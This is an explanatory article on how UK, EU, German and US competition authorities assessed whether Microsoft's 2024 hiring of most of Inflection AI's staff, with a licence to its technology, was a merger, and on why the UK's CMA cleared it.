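# How competition regulators reviewed Microsoft's 2024 hiring of Inflection AI's staff

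## The March 2024 deal and the merger rules it met

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of the American start-up Inflection AI, including two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and paid for a licence to its technology. Microsoft did not buy the company, which continued under a new chief executive. An "acquihire" is usually the purchase of a start-up for its staff, though some people, including regulators, also use the word when the buyer hires the team without buying the company. A deal of this second kind is called a "reverse acquihire" if, like Microsoft's, it includes a technology licence and leaves the start-up in existence.

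Competition authorities can examine mergers and block or undo those that would do harm. Over the following months, authorities in the UK, the European Union, Germany and the United States each asked whether this deal was a merger they could review. The three European authorities all decided it was a merger, but only the British one ruled on its effects, and it cleared the deal.

### Inflection and Microsoft before the deal

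Suleyman, Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and Simonyan had helped lead the work on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Hoffman sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft.

Inflection's main product was Pi, a free chatbot that it released in May 2023. The company meant Pi to be a companion, something between a coach and a confidante, and advertised its "EQ", or emotional intelligence, alongside its accuracy. Pi ran on Inflection's own foundation models, the latest of which was Inflection 2.5. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on vast amounts of data, that developers use to build products such as chatbots. The fullest official account of the business is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the decision of the UK's Competition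 and Markets Authority (CMA).

Training such models takes a great deal of computing power, and Inflection had raised large sums to pay for it. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft names Suleyman head of consumer AI, Microsoft AI*, Inflection announced a $1.3 billion funding round in June 2023, led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and the chip maker Nvidia, and said that it was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) put the total raised at more than $1.5 billion, which is over $20 million for each of the company's 70 or so employees. After Pi's launch, however, Suleyman told Bloomberg that the company had not found an effective business model. It had begun work on an "AI studio", which would supply models to businesses, but the CMA found that those plans were still at an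 early stage in March 2024.

Microsoft was already one of Inflection's backers and had given the start-up a line of credit. It also competed with Inflection, developing its own foundation models and offering a free consumer chatbot, Copilot (formerly Bing Chat). Its cloud service, Azure, rented out computing power that other companies used to train and run their models.

Microsoft's largest stake in AI was its partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI since 2019 and built OpenAI's models into its own consumer and business products. In the Inflection case, the CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's, on the basis that the 2019 investment had let Microsoft materially influence OpenAI's policy. A separate inquiry into the partnership was still open, and the CMA said it had reached no view in that inquiry.

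### What the two companies agreed

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the hires to employees on 19 March 2024 in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (Nadella, 2024). Suleyman would run a new organisation, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. The existing teams behind Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser would report to Suleyman. Nadella said that "several members of the Inflection team" had also chosen to join, which understated the number, and assured them that OpenAI remained Microsoft's "most strategic and important partnership".

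The memo did not mention the contracts behind the move. A letter of intent was dated 1 March, and Microsoft's board saw a presentation on the plan dated 12 March. The CMA set out five parts to the deal: job offers, a technology licence, a waiver of legal claims, a larger line of credit and a transition services agreement. "The transaction" below means all five.

The job offers were the central part of the deal. Most of Inflection's staff left and signed new contracts with Microsoft rather than transferring under their old ones, while a few stayed or went elsewhere. Microsoft gained a team used to working together on consumer chatbots, and the staff could continue that work with Microsoft's far larger budget.

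The licence let Microsoft use Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of signing. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. According to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*, the rights went further, allowing Microsoft to reuse the technology and sell it on Azure. Because the licence was non-exclusive, Inflection could still license the same technology to anyone else. The licence fee was Inflection's main payment from the deal.

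Under the waiver, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claim against Microsoft for soliciting and hiring the staff, in return for a further payment. The CMA found that Microsoft's job offers were conditional on the waiver.

The other two agreements mainly helped Inflection. Microsoft raised the balance available on Inflection's credit line, which Maginative put at $140 million, and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. Under the transition services agreement, Microsoft temporarily lent some of its new recruits back to Inflection as engineering and technical support. Inflection needed them because it had just lost most of the people who knew how its systems worked.

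Microsoft also took over access to some computing clusters. The CMA treated this as part of the deal's overall impact, although it was not among the five listed agreements.

Microsoft told the CMA that it did not buy Inflection because it had already built Copilot and had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA thought that Microsoft's internal documents supported this account "to an extent". The documents also indicated two further motives, both of which the CMA redacted from the published decision.

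### The money

The CMA also blacked out every price in the deal and the number of people who moved. The published figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The Information, a technology news site, first reported a payment of about $650 million, and Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) gave the same sum from its own source. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* broke it down into $620 million for the licence and around $30 million for the waiver.

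Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, examined the contracts and put the deal's value above €400 million in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). This figure is consistent with the press reports but does not confirm them.

The $650 million does not include what Microsoft promised the staff. A source with direct knowledge of the deal told Fast Company Middle East that the total, including pay, was probably more than $1 billion. Suleyman's package included Microsoft shares that vest over ten years.

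Much of the licence fee went to Inflection's investors. Maginative reported that those in the first major funding round would get back 1.5 times what they had put in, and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times. A return of 1.1 times on $1.3 billion is $1.43 billion, more than twice the reported payment, so if the multiples are right, the fee can have covered only part of those returns. The Information reported more cautiously that the fee would "help provide" investors with a modest return. The investors also kept their shares in Inflection.

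### What Inflection kept

Inflection still owned its models, its other intellectual property and Pi. Microsoft did not receive Pi's users or their data. In *The new Inflection* (2024), a statement published on the day of the announcement, Inflection AI named Sean White, formerly of Mozilla, as chief executive, said Hoffman would stay on the board, and promised "no immediate changes" to Pi.

The same statement announced that Inflection would shift its business to its AI studio, building custom models for commercial customers. White, in *Redefining the Future of AI*, described products with "custom personalities to match their brand". Inflection would also offer Inflection 2.5 on Azure, and later on other clouds, through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. With this plan and a much smaller staff, Inflection needed fewer chips. Within days, Bloomberg reported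 that it was trying to reduce its computing capacity and wanted a partial refund from its cloud supplier, CoreWeave.

### How merger control works

When two competitors combine, customers have one fewer firm to choose from, and prices may rise or products may stop improving. Merger control is the law that lets an authority examine a combination of businesses and, if necessary, block or undo it.

A competition authority first decides whether it has the power to review a deal. That depends on whether the law counts the deal as a merger and, usually, on the deal's size. Most systems set a notification threshold, a level of turnover or deal value above which companies must report a merger, so a merger can escape review because it is too small. If the authority does have the power to review the deal, it then decides whether the deal would harm competition.

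In the UK, companies may choose whether to report a merger, as the CMA's *Mergers* explains. The CMA can also open a case itself, as it did here after its own staff identified the deal. It must find a "relevant merger situation", the UK term for a deal it has power to review. This requires two "enterprises" to have come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, whichever legal entity carries them out. Under the rules that applied in 2024, the deal also had to meet one of two size tests (the current rules have a third). The first was based on the turnover of the business that changed hands, and Inflection's was too small. The second, the share of supply test, was met if the merged businesses supplied at least 25% of some category of goods or services and the deal added to that share. If the CMA finds a relevant merger situation, it assesses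 in a first phase whether there is a realistic prospect of a "substantial lessening of competition". If there is, an in-depth second phase follows.

In the EU, companies must notify the European Commission of any "concentration", meaning a lasting change of control or structure, that exceeds the EU's turnover thresholds. The Microsoft-Inflection deal did not exceed them. The Commission could still review it through an Article 22 referral, in which a member state asks the Commission to review a smaller merger that affects trade between member states and threatens competition in the requesting state. The European Commission (2024) invited member states to make such requests, and seven did. The seven states withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that a state cannot refer a merger it has no power to review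 itself.

German law requires companies to notify the Bundeskartellamt of mergers above certain turnover thresholds, and of those worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany.

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report large acquisitions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. They must then wait 30 days before closing, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The US Federal Trade Commission Announces Revised HSR Filing Fees* (2024). On 6 March 2024, thirteen days before Microsoft's announcement, the lowest reporting threshold rose from $111.4 million to $119.5 million, according to Belin, Ciani-Dausch and Schwartz's *FTC Announces 2024 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2024). Microsoft's reported $650 million payment was more than five times the new threshold, but the threshold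 applies only to acquisitions that the Act covers.

In the UK, the CMA normally has four months after a completed merger becomes public to refer it to a second phase. For this deal, that period would have ended in July 2024. The CMA extended it by 20 working days by agreement, and again for the period from 9 May to 12 June because the parties had failed to comply with its formal demands for information. The extensions moved the deadline to 20 September.

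### Timeline

All dates are in 2024. The UK entries follow the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the authority's public record of the case.

- 19 March: Microsoft announces that it has hired Suleyman, Simonyan and other Inflection staff; Inflection names White as chief executive.
- 21 March: A source tells Reuters that Microsoft is paying about $650 million.
- 24 April: The CMA invites comments on the transaction.
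- 9 May: The CMA's invitation to comment closes.
- July: The European Commission concludes that the transaction meets the criteria for an Article 22 referral.
- 16 July: The CMA opens its phase 1 investigation.
- 3 September: The EU's Court of Justice gives judgment in the Illumina/Grail case.
- 4 September: The CMA clears the transaction.
- 18 September: The European Commission announces that all seven member states have withdrawn their requests and that it will take no decision.
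- 24 October: The CMA publishes the full text of its decision, with confidential details removed.
- 29 November: The Bundeskartellamt announces that it has no power to review the transaction and has closed its case.

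## Whether hiring a team and licensing its technology is a merger

Under UK law, the Microsoft-Inflection deal was a merger only if Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise". Microsoft said it had recruited some people and licensed some technology, and that Inflection still owned the business they came from. The CMA decided that Microsoft had taken over a substantial part of that business. The CMA published both arguments at length, whereas the European Commission and the Bundeskartellamt published only short statements of their reasons.

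### Microsoft's case

Microsoft first argued that recruiting from another company was how a healthy job market normally works, and was "self-evidently not the acquisition of an enterprise". It said each person had chosen to resign from Inflection and accept an individual offer. No offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, and no minimum number had to accept, so Microsoft could not be certain how many would come. Microsoft contrasted this with a sale in which the two companies agree to transfer a workforce, or in which employment contracts pass to the buyer automatically under the UK's TUPE rules.

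Microsoft argued that the licence added little, since it was non-exclusive and meant to protect the new employees from lawsuits. Inflection still owned Pi and its intellectual property, and could develop, license or market them as it chose. Microsoft said that the buyer of a business controls its "commercial destiny", and that it had no such control over what Inflection had kept.

Microsoft returned to this argument on 30 August 2024, five days before the decision. Inflection had just announced that it would limit how many messages free users could send to Pi while it built up its enterprise business, and that it would let users export their data. Microsoft took this as further evidence that Inflection still controlled Pi's future.

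Microsoft also disputed what Inflection's business had been. It described Inflection as a single AI studio whose consumer and enterprise sides were inseparable, because Pi proved that the technology worked and business customers would eventually pay for it. Microsoft said that business had not continued inside Microsoft, where the former Inflection staff worked only on Microsoft's own AI projects, centred on Copilot.

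Microsoft concluded that it had acquired only "bare assets", the people and tools a company uses to build its own business. By design, UK merger control does not cover such purchases. A company that grows by hiring staff and buying equipment is not merging, even if both came from a competitor.

### The SeaFrance test

The leading case on the difference between bare assets and an enterprise concerns cross-Channel ferries. SeaFrance stopped sailing between Dover and Calais in November 2011. In January 2012 a French court put the company into liquidation, and most of its employees lost their jobs. Groupe Eurotunnel, the operator of the Channel Tunnel, bought the ships, brand and other assets that July, and a cooperative formed by former employees supplied the crews. When the service resumed in August, 80% to 90% of its staff had worked for SeaFrance.

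The CMA treated the purchase as a merger and banned Eurotunnel from using SeaFrance's passenger ships to run ferries from Dover for ten years. The Court of Appeal found this irrational, because the redundancies had cut the link between the crews and the old business. The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the CMA's finding. Lord Sumption (2015), in *Société Coopérative de Production SeaFrance SA v The Competition and Markets Authority*, set two conditions for treating a collection of assets as an enterprise:

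1. The assets must give the buyer more than it could have got by going into the market and hiring staff, buying equipment and so on separately.
2. The extra benefit must come from the fact that the target business had previously used those assets in combination.

Sumption called this "economic continuity", which means, roughly, that the assets are still worth more together than separately. The ferry purchase met both conditions because the ships had been maintained and the crews already knew them, so Eurotunnel could restart the service faster, more cheaply and with less risk. SeaFrance's parent company had also offered €25,000 for each former employee rehired to work on the ships, which tied the crews to the vessels.

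It did not matter that the staff had lost their jobs and signed new contracts. Sumption reasoned that if SeaFrance had kept its employees on gardening leave instead, the legal position would have changed, but the buyer would have obtained the same thing.

That reasoning weakens Microsoft's argument about resignations and individual offers. In other respects, the ferry case was easier for the CMA. Eurotunnel and the cooperative obtained substantially all of SeaFrance's assets, and everyone before the Supreme Court accepted that the merger finding required both the ships and the crews. Microsoft did not receive Inflection's brand or users, and its licence was non-exclusive. SeaFrance had also closed, while Inflection was still running Pi.

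### How the CMA applied the test

An enterprise can be just part of a business's activities, so it did not matter to the CMA that Inflection survived as a company or kept some of its business. The CMA identified the relevant part as the development of consumer AI, which had occupied most of Inflection's staff. Selling to other companies had been a secondary plan. The CMA therefore did not accept that it had to show Microsoft had taken on Inflection's whole business model.

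The CMA next considered the team's know-how. Under its published guidance, a group of employees can be an enterprise if their know-how allows a particular business activity to continue. The CMA thought this especially likely in AI, where models quickly become obsolete. A model loses value if its owner no longer has the people able to improve it, so the development team is the core of the business. The CMA first said that Inflection's know-how "may be sufficient" to constitute an enterprise, but four paragraphs later it said that the team and its know-how "would be sufficient".

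The licence reinforced that conclusion because it covered all of Inflection's existing intellectual property relevant to developing foundation models and chatbots. Whatever its reason for wanting the licence, Microsoft ended up with almost all of the staff, their know-how and the right to use what they had built. The CMA also cited the transition services agreement, which required former employees to help Inflection's new ones. The finding did not depend on Microsoft's access to computing clusters.

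The CMA then made the comparison that SeaFrance requires. If Microsoft had recruited AI specialists from many different employers, it would not have had a team with established projects, priorities and ways of working, ready to start on Microsoft's products immediately. The team had experience in giving chatbots emotional intelligence and in fine-tuning models (training them further for a particular use). Microsoft gained this advantage because the staff had already done this work together at Inflection, so both conditions were met.

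As evidence that the work had continued, the CMA cited papers for Microsoft's board, Suleyman's remarks to Inflection staff on 19 March, and internal documents from before and after the deal. It redacted almost all of their contents. The CMA concluded that the team carried on at least Inflection's consumer AI activities within Microsoft, but the published decision doesn't include enough detail to show whether the team continued the same projects or did similar work on a different product.

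The CMA gave little weight to the fact that the job offers did not depend on one another. Companies compete hard for AI staff, so it was unsurprising that Microsoft would hire any one of these people without the others. The offers also all depended on Inflection and its shareholders agreeing with Microsoft to waive legal claims, which ordinary recruitment does not require.

Microsoft's strongest remaining argument is that Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi. The CMA's answer is convincing if the business was mainly the ability to develop a chatbot, because nearly everyone with that ability had left. It is less convincing if the business was Pi itself, which Inflection still supplied.

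### Why ChatGPT counted towards Microsoft's share

After finding an enterprise, the regulator also had to establish that the deal met the share of supply test, which requires a combined share of at least 25% and some increase in share from the deal.

Microsoft argued that there was no increase to measure. Engineers do not have a share of the chatbot market, it said, and neither Pi nor its users had moved. The CMA replied that the business it had identified supplied chatbots through Pi before the deal and through the development of Copilot afterwards. Pi's share just before the deal was therefore the best available measure of what Microsoft had gained. The CMA used web visits in February 2024, publishing the results as ranges:

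| Chatbot | Share of UK visits to 14 selected chatbots |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% |
| All three | 60–70% |

Copilot and Pi had a combined share of at most 10%, well below the threshold. Adding ChatGPT brought the total to at least 60%. Pi's share provided the required increase, which could be of any size.

The data came from SimilarWeb, a web traffic analysis company, and covered chatbots that Microsoft had selected at the CMA's request. Microsoft objected that the figures left out mobile apps and the versions of Copilot built into its other software. The CMA accepted that the data had limits but thought them good enough for this purpose. Chatbots missing from the list are unlikely to have changed the result, because to dilute a 60% share to 25% they would have needed 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 listed chatbots combined.

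The CMA has wide discretion over which category of goods or services to use, and the category need not be a market in the economic sense. On the measure it chose, the deal qualified only if ChatGPT was treated as Microsoft's, but the CMA might have found another category in which the deal qualified without OpenAI.

The CMA did so on the basis of "material influence", the lowest of three levels of control in UK merger law. It means the ability to influence a company's policy materially but not to determine it. The next level, de facto control, is the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling legal interest. Material influence is enough for the CMA to be able to treat two companies as no longer distinct. The CMA said Microsoft had acquired this influence with its first investment in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft did not address that investment when it submitted its own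 market share estimates.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), which closed the separate OpenAI inquiry in March, supports this treatment. The CMA again found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It reported that Microsoft had acknowledged this during the inquiry, in a submission dated 7 May 2024, four months before the Inflection decision. OpenAI had initially denied that Microsoft had even this level of influence.

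In March, the CMA concluded that the OpenAI partnership was not a merger it could review. This does not necessarily contradict its earlier decision, because the question in March was whether Microsoft had moved up from material influence to de facto control. The CMA had opened the inquiry after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him days later with Microsoft's support. It found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" through its funding, supply of computing power and rights over OpenAI's technology. But it found no new change of control, because OpenAI could still act against Microsoft's interests, had raised money from other investors and had gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere.

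By then it was too late for the CMA to review the original change in 2019. Its staff had seen no reason to investigate at the time because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. The 2019 investment still gave the CMA the power to review the Inflection deal five years later.

### The UK procedure

The CMA was requesting information from Microsoft on 22 March 2024, three days after the announcement. It opened a first-phase investigation in July, with a decision due by 11 September. Suleyman gave evidence, including a "teach-in" on Inflection and the industry, and the CMA questioned investors, competitors and potential customers. Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, signed the decision on 4 September.

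The CMA concluded that it "is or may be the case" that a merger had taken place. At this stage it needed only to believe this and did not have to prove it.

### The European Commission and the Bundeskartellamt

In a September 2024 statement, the European Commission also treated the deal as a merger, or "concentration" in EU terms, because the agreements together changed the structure of the market. It said that the deal involved "all assets necessary" to transfer Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots to Microsoft, and that Inflection had announced a move into a different activity, the AI studio.

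The Commission saw Inflection's move into the AI studio business as a sign that it was giving up its old position, whereas Microsoft told the CMA that the studio was the business and had stayed with Inflection. The Commission's reading fits Inflection's change of direction better, but its statement did not explain how Microsoft could have acquired Inflection's position in chatbots while Inflection continued to offer Pi. The Commission never had to explain this because the case ended without a formal decision.

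In Germany, the Bundeskartellamt examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders. It concluded that hiring the workforce, together with the terms for using Inflection's key intellectual property, amounted to a "de facto takeover". Its president, Andreas Mundt, said such deals were ultimately about "transferring the competitive potential" of a company by hiring its skilled employees. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) inferred that the authority had probably counted all of Inflection's turnover when checking its thresholds, because it thought Microsoft had taken over the company's entire competitive potential.

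The Bundeskartellamt had been more cautious about an earlier case. In 2017 it blocked the ticketing company Eventim from merging with the booking agency Four Artists. Two years later, Four Artists' managing director and 27 of its 45 employees left for a new Eventim subsidiary. According to Noerr's *Acqui-hire* (2024), the Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, called this "annoying" but said the authority could not review it.

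Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*, a commentary by German competition scholars, proposed that a group hire can be a merger if the group has a distinct market position that moves with it and forms a relevant part of the old company. This test would cover both cases, since Four Artists' performers followed their agents to Eventim and Inflection's staff took their know-how with them. The commentary noted that another German scholar, von Wallenberg, had taken a different view in 2023. Unlike Eventim, which had poached the agents, Microsoft hired Inflection's staff under agreements with Inflection and its shareholders.

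### Whether ordinary hiring is now at risk

Ronan Scanlan, a competition lawyer at Steptoe, warned on the day of the UK decision that "a vast number of companies" might now have to check whether their recruitment counted as a merger. Because the CMA can open a case on its own initiative, a company planning to hire a group from a competitor may want legal advice first. Scanlan suggested that the CMA could have reached the same conclusions with a "quick look" instead of a full first-phase investigation.

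The Inflection case suggests that most hiring from rivals will not count as a merger. Microsoft hired nearly the whole company, including its chief executive and chief scientist. It also licensed all the relevant technology, obtained a waiver from the shareholders and arranged for its recruits to help run what was left of Inflection. An employer that hires several people from a rival without such arrangements will usually get no more than it could have found on the open market, so the hiring would not meet the SeaFrance test. Most hires would also fall short of the UK's size tests. In a 2025 review of the CMA's AI cases, the law firm Weil agreed that not every transfer of employees would qualify, although it called the decision "a significant expansion" in how the CMA applied its powers. The Inflection deal was the first of its kind that the CMA had reviewed.

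That reassurance has limits, because the CMA said the team and its know-how would have been enough without the licence. It also said an enterprise has no minimum size, and it redacted the number of people Microsoft hired. A company planning to hire half of a rival's research team cannot tell from the decision whether doing so could count as a merger.

Wolters Kluwer's contributors supported treating some group hires as mergers, but warned that blocking one could stop employees from taking better-paid jobs. If there are few other employers, that would seriously interfere with the freedom to choose one's work, which the German constitution protects. They preferred milder conditions, such as requiring Microsoft to lend some of the former Inflection staff to a competitor for a fee.

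### Whether a court has tested the finding

Neither Weil nor Wolters Kluwer's contributors, both writing in 2025, mentioned a court challenge to the UK finding. Microsoft had little reason to bring one because the CMA had cleared the deal. It also had little reason to contest the reasoning of the Commission and the Bundeskartellamt, which closed their cases without ruling on the deal's effects.

If a similar case does reach court, SeaFrance indicates that a challenge would have a better chance against the CMA's claim that staff alone can be an enterprise than against its finding that Microsoft, with both the staff and the licence, had acquired part of Inflection's business. Lord Sumption held that the meaning of "enterprise" is a question of law, on which courts owe the CMA's expertise no special deference. A court could therefore decide for itself whether a team and its know-how can be an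 enterprise without other assets. Applying the test to particular facts is a matter for the CMA's expert judgment, and a court should intervene there only if the conclusion is irrational.

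## Whether the deal reduced competition in AI

The CMA cleared the deal because it thought Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. Other European authorities had been worried enough to want an investigation, and the CMA's chief executive had warned in spring 2024 about the AI deals large technology companies were making.

### The case for concern

The Dutch competition authority, ACM, was among those that asked the European Commission to review the deal. It explained why in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, a statement announcing that it had withdrawn the request. ACM said that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had been a success and that the company's user base had grown substantially "in a short period of time". It feared that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant, which would leave consumers and businesses with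 fewer chatbots to choose from and might make other companies slower to innovate or enter the market.

These were reasons to investigate, not findings. ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, said it "remains to be seen" whether Microsoft's stronger position would do any harm. ACM also wrote that Microsoft had obtained the intellectual property rights over Inflection's model and Pi, but Microsoft had only a non-exclusive licence.

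In July 2024, the European Commission took the view that the deal met the criteria for an Article 22 referral. Those criteria include a threat to competition, so the Commission must have thought harm was at least possible. But it did not describe that harm in its September statement, saying only that Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots had passed to Microsoft, which would have little effect on competition if that position was weak.

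On 11 April 2024, about three weeks after Microsoft announced the hires, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, raised wider concerns about partnerships in AI. Cardell's speech in Washington, *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, presented the findings of *AI Foundation Models* (2024), an update on the CMA's research into the industry. Cardell said the CMA had started the research "curious" and now had "real concerns". It had counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Cardell feared that such companies could keep challengers out by controlling computing power, data and expertise, and that partnerships would add to their existing power.

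In the speech, Cardell accepted that companies were free to recruit, but said competition would suffer if the richest ones made it impossible for challengers to hire and keep the few people able to build these models. She said regulators also had to watch for talent deals whose outcome resembled a full acquisition. Cardell did not name Inflection, though the CMA was already questioning Microsoft about it.

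Cardell was worried about the combined effect of many deals, but in a merger review the CMA assesses what a single deal changes. It could clear the Inflection deal without abandoning those concerns. In its decision, the CMA said it was aware of the partnerships forming across the industry, but it did not assess their combined effect.

### What the CMA had to decide

In its first-phase review, the CMA asks whether a deal has a "realistic prospect" of harming competition. The probability of harm can be below 50%, as long as it is more than fanciful. The CMA cleared the deal at this stage, which means it found no realistic prospect of harm.

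The CMA looked for only one kind of harm, "horizontal unilateral effects", which come from the loss of a direct competitor. It considered this risk in the global markets for consumer chatbots, where Pi competed with Copilot and ChatGPT, and for foundation models, which Inflection had begun to offer to businesses.

Two parts of the CMA's approach made it easier to find that the deal harmed competition. Its guidelines did not require it to show that Inflection's future products would probably have succeeded, because losing a company's efforts to innovate can itself weaken competition. It also measured the deal's effects against conditions before March 2024, when Inflection still had its team. Neither company had suggested a different comparison, although Microsoft might have benefited from arguing that Inflection was about to abandon the consumer market anyway.

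### Web visits and Pi's growth

Pi had at most 5% of UK web visits to chatbots in February 2024. It ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the CMA's data, far behind the ninth, and ChatGPT had at least 12 times as many visits. Between January and April, Pi's visits barely grew, while those of many competitors rose materially. ChatGPT's share fell from 60–70% to 50–60% as people tried alternatives, and the share of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose from 0–5% to 5–10%.

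Microsoft supplied these figures and selected the chatbots. This is probably not a serious flaw, because Microsoft benefited if Pi's share looked small, and leaving a chatbot off the list could only make it look bigger.

The lack of data on app use is a bigger problem. Pi had a mobile app, and people could also talk to it in WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger until Inflection withdrew it from both. Neowin's *Inflection pivots from personal chatbot after Microsoft nabs founders* says the company announced this change in May 2024. If people mostly used a companion chatbot like Pi on their phones, web visits would understate its popularity. But its competitors had apps too, so it is unclear whether including app use would raise or lower Pi's share.

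The CMA also collected figures for monthly active users, but it could not calculate shares from them because some important suppliers were missing. It redacted what the figures showed, and said only that the two measures together showed Inflection to be small and not growing relative to its competitors.

The four-month period also includes about six weeks after Microsoft announced the hires on 19 March, when Pi had lost most of the people who built it. Flat traffic in April could therefore have resulted from the deal. The January and February figures predate the announcement, but two months is a short time to judge the growth of a product less than a year old.

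ACM's account of a fast-growing user base need not contradict the CMA's, because the two authorities may have been describing different periods. ACM gave no dates or figures. Pi came out in May 2023. It passed one million daily users in March 2024, according to Section's blog post *Pi had a million users. So why did Inflection just implode* (2024). That growth over ten months would fit ACM's description, even if it had slowed by the start of 2024. If Pi was still gaining users in March, the growth may have been in apps or outside the UK, where the CMA's web data would have missed it. Pi could also have gained users without gaining market share if the whole market was growing.

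Even if ACM was right about growth, Pi was still far smaller than ChatGPT. It is harder to tell whether Pi would have become a serious competitor.

### What Microsoft and other companies thought of Inflection

Companies usually keep track of competitors that worry them, so the CMA searched Microsoft's internal documents for signs that it was concerned about Inflection. The CMA found few references to the start-up and no evidence that Microsoft was responding to its plans. Microsoft regularly compared its products with those of other companies, whose names the CMA redacted.

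The CMA also quoted documents from another source, whose name it redacted too. These mostly listed Inflection alongside start-ups such as Anthropic, Adept and Character.ai. A few, from late 2022 to mid-2023, described it as a potential competitor in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Later ones tended to stress how Inflection differed. The CMA concluded that a larger company had put competitive pressure on Inflection but faced little from it.

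Inflection believed it led the field in emotional intelligence (EQ) and had invested heavily in it. When the CMA asked competing developers about EQ, one said it was very important for chatbots, while another called it a marginal differentiator "at best". Some expected it to matter more in future. Many said Inflection was not unique, and one thought ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.ai all had good EQ in different respects.

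Hardly any of them would rate Pi's EQ, partly because there was no objective way to measure it and partly because they did not know the product. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how good Pi was, but better evidence of how much pressure it put on others, since a company is unlikely to improve its chatbot to keep up with one it has never examined.

Inflection had only about 70 people, but Microsoft told the CMA that its Inflection 2.5 model performed about as well as many competing models on standard tests. The CMA also heard that the model cost less to train and run than some of the leading ones. One competitor replied that Inflection had published only a limited set of results and that newer models had since matched or beaten them. The CMA thought that competitors could easily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if users turned out to want them.

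The CMA's prediction that Inflection was unlikely to become a close competitor is difficult to check. Other companies gave the CMA no evidence on whether Pi could have become stronger. The CMA said it had "compelling evidence" of Inflection's challenges but redacted most of the passages that describe them. The published parts support the prediction. Microsoft argued that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to pay for new models, and Suleyman had admitted that Inflection lacked an effective business model. But Inflection had announced a $1.3 billion funding round only nine months before the deal, and outsiders cannot tell how long that money would have lasted.

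### Foundation models for businesses

The CMA had less to examine in its second market because Inflection had barely entered it. Inflection's website invited businesses to join a waiting list, and the CMA found no sign in Microsoft's documents that anyone at Microsoft had reacted.

The CMA contacted potential customers and described the views of two. One had considered testing Inflection's models, but said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities, such as personality. The other saw nothing that made Inflection stand out. Some of those the CMA consulted thought that EQ might be more valuable in customer service, which could have helped Inflection later. Two customers is a small sample, but the CMA's conclusion does not depend heavily on them because Inflection had so little business in this market.

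### Harms the CMA did not examine

The CMA found that Inflection's team was valuable enough to count as a business, but that Inflection was not much of a competitor. Both findings can be true if Microsoft wanted the team for what they could do with Microsoft's resources, and the published evidence supports that reading. In internal documents, Microsoft often praised the founders' leadership and experience, and two competitors told the CMA that the engineers and managers were among Inflection's main strengths. One of the two also valued Inflection's independence from the largest technology companies.

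If Microsoft mainly wanted the people, the deal's most important effect may have been on who employs scarce AI talent. Technology companies often say they buy start-ups for their staff. Mark Zuckerberg once said that all of Facebook's acquisitions were meant to "get excellent people", according to the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. Critics tend to dismiss this explanation as a cover for removing competitors. The economist Heski Bar-Isaac takes it seriously but argues that acquiring staff can itself be harmful.

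*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2025) models how a company can buy a start-up to gain monopsony power, which here means becoming the only employer for a particular skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer's work is worth $3 million a year to a large company and $2 million to a start-up, and that nobody else needs the engineer's skills. The large company must offer at least $2 million to hire the engineer, but it can offer much less if it buys the start-up and shuts it down. The saving on pay can make the purchase worthwhile even if an employee would have been more productive at the start-up, so the purchase can harm society as well as the employee.

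Volker Nocke presented this work at a CMA workshop in February 2025, five months after the clearance. The slides, by Nocke, Bar-Isaac and Johnson (2025), illustrated why a second employer matters with the example of OpenAI, whose staff were able to overturn their board's decisions in 2023 because they could threaten to move to Microsoft.

The monopsony model does not fit the Inflection deal very well. It assumes that employees have few other places to work, but the CMA found "significant competition" for skilled AI staff, with large pay packages on offer. Some of Inflection's employees took jobs elsewhere.

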